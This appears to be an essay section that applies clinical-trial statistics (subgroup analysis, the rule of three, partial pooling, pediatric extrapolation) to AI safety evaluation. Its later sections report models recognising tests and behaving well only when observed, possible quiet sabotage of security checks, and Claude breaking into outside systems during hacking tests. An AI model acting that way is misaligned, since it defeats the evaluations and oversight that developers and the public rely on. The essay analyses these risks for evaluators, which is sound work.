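The comparison between clinical trials and AI safety tests fails most clearly on harm categories. When Buffenstein and colleagues found that women made up 48.3% of trial participants, they could calculate a shortfall of 3.2 percentage points because women's share of the population is known. Nobody can do the same for a safety test with 16 policy areas, because there is no complete list of harms to compare them with, and the 16 areas might include nearly everything that matters or miss half of it.

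Categories of people are partly social. NIH calls its racial categories "social-political constructs", and its current list has a separate group for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, whom US statistics used to count as white. But moving people between categories doesn't change how many there are, and a census taker can find someone who fits no existing category, whereas nobody can count a harm that no one has thought of.

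An inclusion mandate would be easier to adapt to languages and age groups than to types of harm, because governments count teenagers and Hindi speakers, and a company can estimate how many of them use its product. A regulator could compare those numbers with the company's tests and identify any groups the tests leave out.

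## What the debates over subgroup analysis teach

A rule that makes developers test in Hindi, or with teenagers, produces a separate result for each group, but it doesn't make each result trustworthy. Medical researchers have argued for decades about this problem in subgroup analysis, which means estimating a result separately for parts of the tested population. The analysis can miss a real difference when a group is small, and it can show a false one by chance.

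### Aspirin and birth signs

The best-known false difference comes from ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments in 17,187 patients at 417 hospitals. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported that 9.4% of patients given aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo. If aspirin did nothing, a gap that large would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 such trials.

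According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, editors at the *Lancet* wanted a table of results for different types of patient. The researchers agreed, as long as the first line divided patients by astrological sign.

| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| Everyone | 804 | 1,016 |

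Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% for people born under Gemini or Libra and to cut them by 28% for everyone else. Peto (2011) explains in *Current misconception 3* that the researchers calculated aspirin's effect for each of the 12 signs, then grouped the signs with the least promising results. At the other extreme, aspirin seemed to halve deaths among Capricorns.

A statistical test wouldn't have exposed the mistake. A rough calculation from the published figures, comparing Gemini and Libra with the other ten signs, gives a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time if no real difference existed. But that p-value is valid only if the two signs were chosen in advance, and the researchers chose them from 66 possible pairs after seeing the results.

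Two other subgroups in the same trial showed differences about as large as the astrological one. Aspirin had no apparent effect on deaths among people with diabetes or among those who had already had a heart attack, and either result might have persuaded a doctor to withhold the drug. But another trial had suggested the opposite for diabetes. Among patients with an earlier heart attack, aspirin clearly prevented further ones (38 of 1,454 patients on aspirin had another, compared with 66 of 1,483 on placebo), so it would be odd if it did nothing for their survival.

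### How more comparisons produce more false findings

Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false finding in each comparison. If they make 20 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false finding is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If there are no real differences between subgroups, 12 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, one per birth sign, have a 46% chance of producing at least one false finding. If a developer compared each of 112 cells with the average in this way, it should expect five or six false findings, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%.

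The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each has to meet a threshold of 0.25%, which brings the overall risk of a false positive back to about 5%. The stricter threshold also makes real differences harder to find. A comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold would have only about a 41% chance at the stricter one.

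Researchers make the problem worse when they test each subgroup separately and compare the verdicts. Suppose a drug works equally well in both sexes, but a trial has 800 men and 200 women. The result may be statistically significant for men but not for women because there are fewer women. *Subgroup analysis in clinical trials* calls this practice flawed because it tests the wrong hypothesis. The right test is whether the effects differ from each other. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, used simulated trials to measure the problem. Depending on the trial's characteristics, separate tests found a significant effect in just one subgroup in 7% to 64% of simulations.

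The GISSI heart attack trial showed how nonsignificant subgroup results can mislead. It found strong evidence that the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase saves lives, but the results for patients over 65 and several other groups weren't significant. ISIS-2 later confirmed that the drug helps these patients too. An AI developer could make a more dangerous version of the same mistake by testing 50 prompts in Swahili, finding no significant excess of failures, and announcing that its model is as safe in Swahili as in English.

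### Why differences between effects need large samples

An interaction is a difference in the size of an effect between subgroups, for example when a drug helps women more than men. Detecting one takes far more patients than detecting the overall effect.

Take a trial with N patients, half on a drug and half on a placebo, and let s be the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much individual patients vary. An average over n patients has variance s²/n. Each half of the trial has N/2 patients, so its average has variance 2s²/N. The drug's overall effect is the difference between the two averages, and since the variances of independent averages add up:

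variance of the overall effect = 2s²/N + 2s²/N = 4s²/N

Now split the patients into equal groups of men and women. There are four averages instead of two, each based on N/4 patients and each with variance 4s²/N. The interaction is the drug's effect in women minus its effect in men, which uses all four:

variance of the interaction = 4 × 4s²/N = 16s²/N

The estimate of the interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of the overall effect, so researchers need four times as many patients to measure it as precisely. If the interaction is only half as large as the overall effect, they also have to halve the standard error, which again takes four times as many patients. A trial that needed 1,000 patients to show that a drug works would need 16,000 to show such a difference in its effect between men and women.

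*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) treats half the overall effect as a reasonable default for the size of an interaction. If a drug improves a score by 25 points in one group and 15 in the other, the average effect is 20 and the interaction, the difference between the groups, is 10. But Gelman stresses that this default is an assumption, and that if the drug works in only one group, detecting the interaction takes no larger a sample than detecting the overall effect. The table shows what happens in a trial with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect.

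| Size of the interaction | Power to detect it | Sample needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the overall effect | 80% | The same |
| Equal to the overall effect | 29% | 4 times as large |
| Half the overall effect | 10% | 16 times as large |

The required sample is even larger when the subgroup is small. When a group makes up a fraction p of the patients, the variance of the estimated interaction is 4s²/(Np(1 − p)). If the group is a tenth of the trial, detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes about 11 times the sample needed to detect the overall effect, and detecting an interaction half that size takes about 44 times.

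Even a statistically significant result is misleading at 10% power. In Gelman's example, the true interaction is 0.7 standard errors, but an estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. The estimates that pass this threshold average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value.

AI developers often face an easier question, such as whether a chatbot fails more often in Hindi than in English. Answering it means comparing two averages instead of four, so the fourfold penalty doesn't apply. The penalty does apply when they ask whether a new safeguard reduces failures as much in Hindi as in English. Gringras's experiment with agent software involved this second kind of question, since the same scaffold made one model much more sycophantic and another much less. Detecting a gap that wide takes far fewer test questions than detecting the small average change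 across the models.

### The dispute over powering every subgroup

These sample sizes explain much of the argument over the NIH Revitalization Act. The 1993 law required a "valid analysis", and if that had meant a reliable answer for every group in every trial, many trials would have been too expensive to run.

The Institute of Medicine committee that examined the law in 1994 supported its aim but opposed that reading. In *Implementation*, the final chapter of its report (National Academies Press), the committee argued that justice depends on the national research program as a whole, and that applying a rule mechanically to each study could leave too little money for an adequate range of research. It also warned that analyses based on too few people could harm the groups they were meant to help by putting "seemingly valid but erroneous conclusions" into the literature.

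The Institute of Medicine committee favored enrolling enough men and women to analyze them separately when substantial evidence points to a large difference between the sexes. Body weight alone can be a reason to expect one. A fixed 700-milligram dose gives a typical man 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and a typical woman about 12, which matters if the drug is toxic at slightly higher doses.

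In *Inclusion of women and minorities in clinical trials*, Freedman, Simon and colleagues (1995) defended a weaker reading of the law from the viewpoint of NIH's trial specialists. They suggested large trials for conditions where earlier evidence pointed to a sex difference. In its guidelines, NIH (2000) likewise interpreted the law as giving researchers a chance to detect major differences, as well as subtler ones that later trials could examine.

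People who wanted more attention to sex differences had a good argument for running even low-powered analyses. In *Doubly blind*, Phillips and Hamberg (2016) would prefer trials large enough to study women and men separately, but they argue that examining interactions gives at least a hint of how such characteristics affect the results. Pooling can also make these analyses more informative. If sixteen similar trials each have a 10% chance of detecting an interaction, combining them gives sixteen times the sample and raises the chance to 80%.

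The Institute of Medicine's *Women's Health Research* (2010) describes two cases where this worked, at least in part. Of five trials of cholesterol-lowering statins published between 1994 and 1998, one enrolled only men and the other four had 14% to 19% women. None could say much about women alone, but a combined analysis concluded that statins reduced risk about equally in both sexes. (Researchers have since questioned how well statins prevent a first heart attack or stroke.)

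The second case is aspirin. Separate trials had suggested that it prevented first heart attacks in men but not in women. Researchers then pooled individual patients' records from 22 trials and found no sex difference in aspirin's effect on serious cardiovascular events overall. Among people without earlier heart disease, it prevented slightly fewer heart attacks and slightly more strokes in women than in men. Aspirin protected both men and women who already had heart disease.

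Accumulating results across trials fails if researchers publish only the striking ones. The sixteen trials would then contribute mainly the lucky estimates, which are more than three times too large. The Institute of Medicine found that most trials don't publish results for key subgroups, and that the rest present them in ways that are hard to combine. Of the 57 trials Phillips and Hamberg sampled from leading journals, only 22% analyzed sex differences. The advocates were right about what weak analyses could achieve, but the committee's worry was justified as long as so many of those analyses stayed unpublished.

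Assuming that groups differ can also do harm. In the 1970s, researchers stopped a trial of estrogen in men because it showed no benefit and a trend toward more cardiovascular deaths. The men had received much higher doses than women usually took, so doctors considered the result irrelevant to women and kept prescribing them hormones to prevent heart disease. A large trial in women later linked combined hormone therapy to a higher risk of heart disease. Because the drugs and doses differed, the men's trial couldn't have established the risk to women, but it was a reason to run the women's trial sooner.

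Results from separate AI tests are harder to combine than results from medical trials. Aspirin is the same drug in every trial, but a developer may replace its chatbot several times a year, and ten small tests of ten different versions can't establish how the newest one behaves in Hindi. However, AI testers can often afford the large samples that the committee thought unreasonable for trials, because adding 1,000 written prompts costs far less than adding 1,000 patients.

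### Judging a claim about a subgroup

Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, created a standard way to judge whether a subgroup difference is real. The instrument, known as ICEMAN, grew out of 36 criteria that earlier researchers had suggested. Fifteen experts narrowed these down, and 17 potential users tried out drafts. For a single trial it asks five questions:

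1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference beforehand?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does a test for interaction suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the researchers test only a few possible differences, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If they divided people by a continuous measure such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cutoffs?

Each question has four possible answers, from definitely less credible to definitely more credible. The user then rates the claim's overall credibility, without a formula, from very low (roughly, a less than 25% chance that the difference exists) to high (more than 75%). A very low p-value isn't enough to make a claim credible if the claim does badly on the other questions. The birth-sign result would do reasonably well on the third question but fail the first, second and fourth.

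*Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* examined phase 3 cancer trials from 2004 to 2020. Nearly half presented subgroup results in their main article, but less than 1% controlled the overall risk of false findings. Most claims of a subgroup difference had low or very low credibility on ICEMAN. These results matter because regulators have sometimes approved a drug for everyone because of a good result in one subgroup, and have sometimes limited approval to a subgroup even though the drug worked in the trial as a whole.

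ICEMAN's reliability is less certain than its scale suggests. Its p-value thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005 are a compromise among experts. Researchers rarely repeat a trial to check a subgroup claim, so Schandelmaier and colleagues doubt there will ever be enough data to tell how often claims rated "high credibility" are true.

The instrument also applies only to claims that a difference exists. AI developers are more likely to want to claim that there is no difference, which requires other criteria. A developer that says its model is equally safe in ten languages would have to say how large a difference it considers negligible, then show that its results rule out anything larger.

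### Gender Shades

Splitting results can also expose a failure that an average hides. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall, the products were right 88% to 94% of the time. The table shows the error rates for two of the products.

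| Group | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The third product, Face++, misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Splitting the results by sex or skin type alone would have hidden part of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was about 11% for all women and 13% for all darker-skinned people, both well below its 20.8% rate for darker-skinned women.

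This finding is much stronger than the one about birth signs. Buolamwini and Gebru had a reason to expect it, since about 80% or more of the faces in two standard test sets were lighter-skinned. They compared only four groups, and all three products had their highest error rate on the same one. The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to estimate IBM's error rate for them at between roughly 29% and 40%. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between that and the 0.3% rate for lighter-skinned men.

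The result also led to improvements. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% and IBM's to about 17%.

Researchers have found similarly large gaps in language models. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Grok 4.20's results on American and Spanish prompts differed by 45 points. That pair deserves some suspicion, because ten models and ten countries give 100 results to pick from, but a gap that large is hard to explain by selection alone. Its cause is unclear, because each country had its own prompts and the Spanish set may have been harder for this model. The midterm study's comparison of Spanish and English is easier to interpret, because it used the same voting questions in both languages.

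### A hundred prompts per language

Most differences are smaller than these, and ordinary tests are often too small to find them. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 prompts equally among ten languages, and the chatbot fails 5 of the 100 prompts in one language. The measured failure rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. If the chatbot fails 50 of all 1,000 prompts, the rate is also 5%, but the interval is only 3.7% to 6.5%. The developer would need 10,000 prompts to get that precision in every language.

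Suppose an evaluation runs 100 prompts in each of ten languages, and the model fails 5 times in one language and 10 times in another. The observed failure rate is twice as high in the second language, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +12 percentage points, so the second language could even be slightly safer. Distinguishing a true rate of 5% from one of 10% with 80% power takes about 430 prompts in each language. And if the true rate were 5% in all ten languages, there would be a one in four chance that at least one had 10 or more failures.

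Published results can rest on even fewer cases than this. Anthropic reported a 60% success rate in long API conversations about self-harm, with a margin of error of 14 points either way. If that is a standard 95% interval, it implies fewer than 50 conversations. Splitting them among seven languages would leave about seven each, and a language in which four of seven went well could have a true success rate anywhere from 18% to 90%.

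Running each prompt many times doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. If m is the number of answers per prompt and r is the correlation between them, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 100 prompts, ten answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers carry as much information about the average failure rate as about 180 answers to separate prompts. New prompts usually add more information than repeats, if the developer can write good ones in that language.

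Another way to get more from a small test is to count something more common than the outcome that matters most. Peto suggests this for cancer trials, where recurrences may give more stable subgroup results than deaths. An AI tester could count every answer that breaks a safety rule, as well as the few that are dangerous. If 30 of 100 answers break a rule and 5 are dangerous, the relative margin of error for the rate of rule-breaking is about a third of that for the rate of dangerous answers. This helps only if the two rates rise and fall together across subgroups. A model might often omit a crisis line in one language but give dangerous advice more often in another.

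### Borrowing information from other groups

A developer can combine each of ten noisy results with the overall average instead of choosing between them. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group recommended giving the overall result more weight than a subgroup's own result when the subgroup looks unusual but there is little evidence of real differences. The general method, called partial pooling, moves each group's estimate toward the average and moves the noisiest estimates furthest. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea when they pulled their estimates for individual prompts in individual languages toward zero.

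In its simplest form, the new estimate is:

w × (the group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the average rate)

The weight w is t² / (t² + v), where t is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups and v is the variance from testing a limited number of prompts.

Suppose earlier tests showed that failure rates average 5% across languages, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 100 prompts per language, the variance from sampling is about 4.75, so w is 4 / (4 + 4.75), or 0.46. A language with 12 failures would get an estimate of 8.2%, and a language with one failure would get 3.2%. If the languages really do vary as the developer assumes, the typical error falls from about 2.2 percentage points to 1.5 without any extra testing.

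Partial pooling is risky for a language that doesn't fit the pattern. If the true failure rate in Javanese is 20%, the chatbot will fail about 20 of the 100 prompts, and partial pooling will turn this into an estimate of about 12%. Pooling doubles the typical error for Javanese, from about 4 percentage points to about 8, even though it improves the estimates for most other languages. With 1,000 prompts in Javanese, the estimate would be about 18%, so more data reduces the distortion. But the languages with the fewest prompts are often those that developers understand least, and pooling changes their estimates most.

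A developer can reduce the distortion by pooling similar languages, or by using a model that allows for occasional extreme groups. Both depend on judgment, because nobody knows in advance which languages are similar for this purpose, and ten languages provide little evidence about how common extreme ones are. At least, the developer should publish the unpooled rate and the number of prompts next to the pooled estimate, so that readers can see that the observed result behind the 12% estimate was 20 failures in 100 prompts.

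When a group's results look bad, collecting new data is a better solution. The Institute of Medicine describes a version of this for clinical trials, in which researchers begin with a small number of women, compare their results with the men's, and enroll more women if the two differ. A developer could test 100 prompts in each language, then write several hundred new ones for any language with 10 or more failures. If a language's true failure rate is 20%, it will almost certainly get a second round. If the rate is 5%, the chance of an unnecessary second round is only about 3%. But a language with a 10% rate would fall short of 10 failures nearly half the time, so a developer that cares about differences of that size has to start with more than 100 prompts.

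Evaluators should judge the second round on the new prompts alone, since the first ones made the language look bad. False alarms also do much less harm here than in medicine. Patients could have died if doctors had believed the result for Gemini and Libra, whereas a developer that wrongly suspects that its chatbot is unsafe in Javanese only has to pay for more testing.

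## What can be claimed about harms nobody measured

A developer has to publish its safety claims while some cells are still empty, even though it can always run more tests. Its evidence from elsewhere determines what it can honestly claim about those cells, and simple statistics show how strong a claim that evidence supports.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in n tests. If its true failure rate is p, each test has a probability of 1 − p of going well, so the probability that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely such a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

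(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 tests and no failures, the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. Gaikwad's 75 English prompts produced no unsafe answers, which supports a bound no lower than 4%. If the chatbot fails, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two, so two failures in 300 tests give a bound of 2.1%.

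If people have a million conversations of the tested kind every day, a bound of 1% still allows up to 10,000 dangerous answers a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need three million tests without a dangerous answer, so ordinary testing can't rule out very rare disasters.

The rule applies only if the tests represent the use that the claim describes. Deliberately hard prompts are acceptable because a bound for hard cases should also hold for easier ones, but prompts that happen to be easy prove little. Repeated prompts provide less evidence than new ones. If the 300 tests are 30 prompts run ten times each, the bound is between 1% and 10%. Failures that the grader misses also raise the bound. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%.

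If nobody has tested for a harm, the number of tests n is 0, and the probability of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 1 for every failure rate p. We therefore can't rule out any failure rate, and the upper bound is 100%.

### Combining tested and untested use

Most products have both kinds of use. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's use falls into tested cells with a bound of 1%, and the other 5% into untested cells. The bound for all use is:

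0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%

The untested cells contribute 5 of the 5.95 percentage points. Running ten times as many tests in the cells already covered would lower the total only to about 5.1%. Sixty clean tests in the untested part would lower it to 1.2%. (Two separate 95% bounds both hold with at least 90% confidence. Using 3.7/n instead of 3/n restores 95% and raises the 1.2% to about 1.5%.)

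The 100% failure rate for the untested 5% is a worst case that nobody expects of a chatbot. A developer that finds it absurd presumably has some reason to expect a lower rate, and should publish that reason.

To calculate the bound, the developer must also know what share of use is untested. If it were 10% instead of 5%, the bound would be 10.9%. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu and colleagues show how much real exposure can matter. They weighted the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, by how often each subject comes up in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

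| Category | Harmful prompts refused | Share of real prompts | Unrefused prompts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The last column applies the paper's formula, which multiplies the share of prompts not refused by the category's share of real prompts. The paper prints about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which don't match the formula and may have been swapped. By the formula, unrefused prompts about sexual content are about 800 times as common as those about self-harm, although the refusal rates differ by only 13 percentage points. The formula leaves out severity, so this ratio doesn't show how much attention each category deserves.

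Yu and colleagues also recommend describing a benchmark result as an "observed frequency" or "empirical rate" instead of a probability. A model that fails 2% of a benchmark's prompts doesn't have a 2% probability of harming its next user, because that user will probably ask about something else.

### When silence is evidence

A developer that has no dedicated test for a harm may point out that nobody has found it, which is evidence against the harm only to the extent that somebody would have found it if it existed.

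Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some harmful tendency, and that existing tests would have revealed it 10% of the time. The tests find nothing. Ignoring false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.18 / 0.98 = 18.4%

The clean result barely changes the probability that the system has the tendency. If the tests had a 90% chance of revealing the tendency, the same result would lower that probability to 2.4%.

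METR uses this kind of evidence openly. In a June progress report, METR (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the things it considers. It also used such evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed partly because, in the months since the model's release, nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. That seems reasonable, since many researchers were using the model and would very likely have noticed such a change.

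A lack of reported incidents is less reassuring about sabotage. In a separate review of the same model, METR (2026) based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without major incidents. People would probably have noticed a clumsy attempt at sabotage in that time, but they might not notice if a model quietly weakened a security check.

Missing data can also be mistaken for reassuring data. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a survey about internal use of its models as a negative answer, which matters when the sample is small. A broken detector can cause the same error on a larger scale. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous use. The lack of alerts for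 any use that fell into the gap was not evidence of safety.

Developers can estimate how sensitive a search is by checking whether it finds cases they already know about. After Claude broke into outside systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched its transcripts for similar incidents. Software first flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents.

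Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search that catches a fraction d of incidents has a d⁴ probability of catching all four, which is about 5% when d is 47%, so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half of all incidents. The four were also alike in that they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them again is weak evidence that the search would catch different kinds of incidents.

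### Estimating the share of unseen harms

Researchers can use a collection of incident reports to estimate how many future reports will be of a type not yet in the collection, even though nobody can name the missing types. The method, from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of types that appear exactly once by the total number of reports. If 400 reports include 20 types that appear once, the estimate is that 20/400, or about 5%, of future reports will be of a new type.

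This works because each of the 400 reports can be treated as if it were the next to arrive. It would look like a new type only if no other report shared its type, which is true of 20 of them. A collection is therefore probably close to complete if almost every type appears many times, but not if it is full of types that appear only once.

The estimate covers the share of future reports, not the number of missing types or their severity. That 5% could be one common type or fifty rare ones, and any of them could be trivial or deadly.

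Biased reporting is a more serious problem, because the method assumes that future reports will arrive the way past ones did. Suppose 30% of all harm occurs in languages that no journalist follows, and takes forms found only in those languages. The estimate would stay at 5% and would be right about future reports, because journalists would keep missing the same cases. But about a third of actual harm would be of types missing from the collection.

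Duplicates distort the estimate too. If a second newspaper covers ten of the 20 single cases and both articles enter the database, the estimate falls to 10/410, or 2.4%, although nobody has learned anything new. A developer could avoid both problems by applying the method to harmful conversations in a random sample of its own logs. It would still miss any harm that its reviewers don't recognize or that happens after the conversation ends.

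### How regulators extrapolate to children

Drug regulators often have to decide whether results in adults apply to children, and they have a formal procedure for doing so. This procedure is a good model for AI developers that want to make claims about an untested group.

The 1994 US rule on children's labeling allowed companies to use evidence from adults to infer that a drug works in children. According to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*, companies had to know that the disease and the response to the drug were similar in both groups, and they still had to study the drug's safety in children and how it moved through their bodies. Regulators elsewhere followed different principles. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, blamed these differences for a seven-to-ten-year gap between a drug's approval for adults and the addition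 of information about children to its label (Regulatory Focus, 2024).

The common guideline, EMA's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024), took effect in the EU in January 2025. (EMA is the European Medicines Agency.) It describes three steps:

1. The company reviews how similar children and adults are in the disease, the way the drug works in the body and the response to treatment. It also lists what it doesn't know.
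2. It plans studies to check its assumptions and fill the most important gaps.
3. It carries out the plan, checks whether the new data support the assumptions, and revises them if they don't.

The similarity doesn't have to be complete. Heart failure mostly has different causes in adults and children, but the form due to dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, is similar in both, so a company can extrapolate for those patients only. But a single difference can rule out extrapolation. If a drug acts only on a receptor that babies don't have in their first six months, it won't work for them, however well it works in adults.

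The new guideline treats similarity between children and adults as a matter of degree, whereas earlier guidance often treated it as a yes-or-no question. The more uncertain the similarity, the more data the company should collect. The company may only need to confirm that a dose produces the same amount of the drug in a child's blood as in an adult's, or it may need a full randomized trial. In limited circumstances it may need no new data. Expert opinion generally isn't enough unless the company has assessed the strength of the evidence behind it.

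Regulators used to consider any extrapolation of safety unacceptable. The guideline now allows it, but recommends considering extra safety data in situations such as when a drug belongs to a new class or when the gap between a helpful and a harmful dose is narrow. Some harms, such as corticosteroids slowing a child's growth, have no adult equivalent, so a trial in adults could never reveal them.

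An AI developer could follow the same steps to extend a claim from English to Swahili. It would first ask whether the model understands Swahili well, whether the harm takes the same form for Swahili speakers, and whether results in one language have predicted results in another. Experiments suggest that results in one language help identify which prompts are risky in another, but not how often the model fails, so the developer would also need some tests in Swahili. If it ran 60 and found no failures, those tests alone would support an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, and good evidence of similarity might justify a lower estimate. Advice to teenagers about puberty or school bullying may be more like the effect of corticosteroids on growth, because tests written for adults wouldn't cover it.

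When there isn't enough evidence about a drug's use in children, US labels carry a standard sentence: "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." This sentence doesn't imply that the drug is dangerous, and labels list known dangers separately. It also helps prevent doctors from mistaking the adult results for evidence about children.

### Four grades of claim

Developers could grade their own claims in a similar way.

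| Grade | What the developer needs | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and bounded | Enough representative tests, and a stated bound | "In 300 tests based on real English conversations with adults about self-harm, the model gave no dangerous answers. For use of this kind, the rate is below 1% at 95% confidence." |
| Inferred on stated grounds | Evidence of similarity to tested cases, and a way to find out if it is wrong | "We have not fully tested Portuguese. We expect results close to those for Spanish, because the two have matched in our last four models and in 60 new prompts. We will withdraw this claim if user reports show otherwise." |
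| Unmeasured | Only honesty | "We have not tested how the model advises users under 18 about eating disorders. Its safety for this use has not been established." |
| Not measurable at present | An account of what the developer tried and why it failed | "The model solved our hardest tasks, so we cannot set an upper limit on this ability. Our estimate rests on earlier models' rate of progress." |

A claim can be tested and bounded even when the result is bad. A developer whose model fails 60 of 300 tests has measured the harm well and should publish the 20% failure rate. The grade describes the strength of the evidence, so a buyer needs to know both the grade and the failure rate.

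Developers can measure some untested harms by running an existing test, but others can't be measured until someone develops a new method. METR ran into such a limit when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR (2026) concluded that it couldn't set an upper bound on the model's capabilities without building more hard tasks. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR inferred this from the model's mistakes, the trend in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

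This problem seems to be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some dangers have never had a good test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

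A developer could use this grade as an excuse. Some companies, for instance, publish nothing about environmental costs, although others have shown that it can be done. A developer should have to describe how it tried to measure the harm, and should lose the grade as soon as anyone else publishes a usable measurement.

### Models that recognize tests

Even a bound obtained from testing is weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested. The rule of three applies to real use only if the model behaves there as it does in tests. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of 300 tests and behaves well in those however it would otherwise behave. Only the other 60 are informative, so the bound rises from 1% to 5%. If the model recognizes every test, the results give no bound. Developers can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without writing that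 down.

METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 mainly because it thought that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the assessment of its behavior, and that some misbehavior had gone unnoticed. Cotra raises a related worry that training may have taught models only to do well on alignment benchmarks.

A model's ability to recognize tests doesn't affect every result equally. A chatbot without accurate information about a state's voter registration deadline will get it wrong whether or not it recognizes the question as a test. The problem is greatest for harms that a model could avoid by changing its behavior, including deception, sabotage and the misuse of tools. Developers can reduce this problem by building tests from real conversations and tasks, which also makes the tests more representative.

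### Anthropic's claim about misalignment

The four grades can be applied to one of the most detailed safety claims any developer has published. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low, up from very low in the previous report. It supported this with eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that Anthropic would probably prevent serious harm from some other forms of misalignment.

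None of this is tested and bounded in the sense of the rule of three, because nobody can sample from a representative set of potential catastrophes. The claim that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely rests on four arguments:

- Earlier Anthropic models make it unlikely.
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The way the company trained these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
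- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

None of the four arguments alone supports "very unlikely", but together they might. Suppose the chance of such misalignment starts at 50%, and each argument divides the odds by three. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 81 and the chance drops to about 1%. If all four would fail for the same reason, they count as one argument and the chance is still 25%. A model that recognized tests and behaved well in them could weaken several of the arguments at once, since Anthropic probably judged its earlier models partly by similar tests.

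The argument from earlier models extrapolates from one generation to the next, so it would fail if capabilities and tendencies changed suddenly as models grow. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation, along with the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes. By the standards of the pediatric guideline, naming these weak points is good practice, but Anthropic would also need a plan for checking them.

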